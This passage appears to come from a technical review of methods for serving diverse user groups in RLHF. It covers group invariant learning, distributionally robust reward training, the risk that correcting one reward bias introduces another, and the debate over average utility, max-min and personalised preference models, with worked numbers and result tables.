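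If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of examples would not explain its poor result. Ramesh and colleagues think the underlying language model was worse at these groups' questions. The test is easier than learning from real preference data, because using each country's most common answer removes all disagreement within the country.

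### Group invariant learning

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that infers the groups while training the policy, without group labels. The method leaves the reward model unchanged. It adds a classifier to the critic, a second network that reinforcement learning already uses to predict how much reward a response will earn. The classifier estimates how likely each response is to belong to each of two groups.

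The classifier and the policy then work against each other. The classifier sorts responses so that the groups' average rewards differ as much as possible, while the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \ldots, R_M)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $R_g$ is the average reward for group $g$ and $M$ is the number of groups. In practice, the classifier separated easy cases, where reward rose quickly, from hard ones, where it rose slowly. The method also multiplies the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy by the probability that a response belongs to the high-reward group, which gives the policy more freedom on hard cases.

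Lowering the better-served group's reward can shrink the variance. Suppose the two groups earn average rewards of 8 and 4, for a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. Cutting the first group's reward to 6 lowers the mean to 5 and the variance to 1. With $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 1$, this raises the objective from 2 to 4, although nobody is better off. With 0.01, the value Zheng and colleagues chose, it lowers the objective from 5.96 to 4.99. In their tests, a policy trained with a value of 1 lost to one trained the standard way more often than it won on two of three tasks.

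They trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare each method's responses with those from standard training. The table gives each method's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group invariant learning | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| The same with a fixed penalty | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
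| Group DRO | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 12.0 | 12.8 | 4.7 |

Human judges favored the full method by similar margins (12.9, 17.7 and 16.9). Much of its lead comes from the adaptive penalty, and with a fixed penalty it did worse than both rivals on harmful prompts. Both rivals were adapted to use the groups that Zheng and colleagues' classifier inferred, and the adapted "Just Train Twice" added a small bonus for the worst group's reward, with no second round of training.

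These are overall win rates, so they don't show whether any badly served group gained. The method also relies on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model has learned to rank the Pell Grant information below other content, raising the lowest scores will not help low-income students. A group can also look badly served just because the model scores its prompts on a lower scale. The method may make a policy perform more evenly across kinds of prompt when the reward model is sound, but it can't recover preferences the reward model never learned.

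### Distributionally robust training without groups

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, avoid groups altogether. They train the reward model for the worst dataset that differs from the training data by no more than a chosen amount:

$$\min_r\; \max_{D:\; \mathrm{TV}(D,\,D_{\text{train}}) \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}(r; D)$$

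The total variation (TV) distance between two datasets is the share of the data that would have to change to turn one into the other. For each batch, the algorithm moves a share $\rho$ of the batch's total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten with $\rho = 0.2$, the two pairs with the lowest loss drop out and the pair with the highest loss counts three times. With $\rho = 1$, only the pair with the highest loss counts.

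In principle this protects groups that nobody has identified, but fully protecting a small group requires a large $\rho$. If a distinct group makes up 10% of the data, a dataset containing only that group is at a distance of 0.9 from the original. With $\rho = 0.2$, the guarantee only covers datasets in which the group's share rises to at most 30%, so the model could still do badly on that group.

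Large values of $\rho$ worked badly in practice. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs, for reward models based on Gemma-2B that Mandal and colleagues trained on 400,000 comparisons.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
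| $\rho = 0.2$ | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| $\rho = 1$ | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

At the best setting, $\rho = 0.2$, the average rose by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Most of that gain seems to come from the weakest of the seven reasoning subsets, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7% in a single run. But accuracy fell by 2.5 points on hard chat, the weakest of the four main categories, which is more than chance would explain. The method therefore lowered worst-group accuracy when the four categories are treated as the groups.

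The same idea worked at larger values of $\rho$ when applied to DPO. Accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of conversations unlike the training data, rose from 61.1% with standard DPO to 64.4% at $\rho = 0.4$.

Because the method does not use groups, it provides no way to tell why a pair is hard. The hardest pair in a batch may reflect a minority's preference, a difficult question or a labelling mistake.

Even when the hard pairs come from a minority, the method mainly weakens the majority's preference and doesn't teach the reward model that users want different things. In the student-aid example, where only some users want the grant information, standard training scores other content 1.39 points above it. With $\rho = 0.2$, the low-income users' share of the weight rises from 20% to 40%, and the lead shrinks to 0.41 points. At $\rho = 0.3$ the lead disappears. Larger values have no further effect,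 because every comparison has the same loss once the scores are equal.

### When fixing one bias creates another

Developers can also correct a known bias directly, for example by penalising length if a reward model scores long answers too highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can push a policy towards a different fault. Reward models tend to favour several surface features that occur together, such as length and a confident tone. If a correction penalises one of them, the policy can still raise its score through the others.

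They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at its release, as the reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward score for every 100 tokens in a response. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty, averaged over four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
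| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. An audit that measured only length would have missed this damage and counted the training as a success. It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy elsewhere. Confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a long way, so pressure to be brief may have harmed the answers directly.

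Lamparth and colleagues prove that this blind spot affects any test on a fixed set of responses. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy and produce identical test results. After training, one policy has improved without side effects, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has exchanged one bias for another with no gain in quality, and the fourth has become worse. Knowing the true quality of every test response would not help, because the trained policy writes responses that the test doesn't contain. A developer can distinguish the four cases by comparing the policy's own responses with and without the correction, provided they also measure features the correction did not target.

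They also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter ones, and for three of those four the link with length was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure did not show this, much as opposite stereotypes cancelled out in the audit of an earlier Skywork model.

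None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Twelve improved the responses that a policy produced or a reward model selected, but their developers didn't track other biases well enough. The remaining 13 had no such test of quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even these tests can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

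The study didn't measure groups of users, but the risk applies to them too. A length penalty meant to help people who like short answers could harm people who rely on the system to signal uncertainty. After fixing a problem for one group, a developer would need to recheck the trained policy's responses for every group.

### Average utility, the worst-off group or personal models

Researchers also disagree about what a reward model should aim for when people want different things. Shirali and colleagues defend average utility. Because comparisons don't reveal the zero point of anyone's utility scale, they argue that a good rule should rank responses the same way wherever those zero points are set. They prove that, under mild conditions, only an affine rule does this, meaning a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant. The average is an affine rule that weights everyone equally. Max-min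 methods choose the response with the highest minimum utility, and moving the zero points can change their ranking.

| | Type A | Type B | Average | Minimum | Type B plus 10 | New average | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 1 |

Adding 10 to type B's utilities leaves response 1 with the highest average utility, but changes the response with the highest minimum utility from response 2 to response 1.

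Anonymous comparisons don't provide enough information to calculate the average reward across users, so Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the preference data with the result. The method requires knowing the types, as well as training and storing a model for each. It also infers strength of feeling from how consistently people choose, so careful annotators may appear to care more than careless ones.

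An equal-weight average can still go against a minority. If low-income students gained 3 from the grant information instead of 10, the average effect would be $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$, which would favor leaving the information out. Counting each low-income user twice would make the total positive. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice of rule a social question. Their theorem allows unequal weights, but someone has to choose and justify them.

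Supporters of max-min methods argue that people shouldn't get a worse system because their group is small. Their case is strongest when the groups' preferences are compatible, as in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, where short, positive film reviews suited both groups. When preferences conflict, protecting the worst-served group can leave most people much worse off. Suppose 99% of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while everyone values another response at 1. Max-min chooses the second, although the first has an average value of 9.9.

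The objection about zero points applies to methods that compare groups' rewards, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids it by comparing losses, which depend only on differences between scores, but a group's loss also depends on how much its members disagree. If they split 75–25 on every pair, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.56 on that group, whereas the loss on a unanimous group can approach zero. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the divided group even though the model could do no better for it. Comparing each group's loss with that of a model trained only on that group would be fairer, but each group would need enough data to train such a model.

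Small groups often have too little comparison data. Mukherjee and colleagues ease this problem by learning features from everyone's comparisons, and their method improved win rates over max-min training by up to 20%.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues against seeking one shared standard, because an average serves a user who may not exist. It argues that a personal model can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. Personalised models beat others by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. The computing required also looks manageable, since one system can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a language model from a single graphics processor.

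The evidence from preference data is less encouraging, since personal information barely improved predictions in PRISM. A personal model fitted to too few choices could serve someone worse than a shared one. Real users may also be closer to the average user than Gârbacea suggests, at least on questions like those in the five-country survey, where people's average choices clustered around the balanced response.

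Personal models also carry risks, which Gârbacea discusses. They require intimate data about users, could manipulate people by exploiting what they know, and may trap users in their existing views. Outsiders will also find the systems harder to audit if every user gets a different one. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, length and technical level adapt to the user, but factual accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall between these two categories and need extra safeguards.

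That boundary fits the available evidence fairly well, because style accounted for most of the disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It doesn't settle how to handle refusals, which annotators also disagreed about and for which Gârbacea would keep one rule for everyone. It also doesn't help new users, whose preferences the system hasn't learned. In both cases the developer still needs a shared standard and must decide how much weight to give the people it serves worst.
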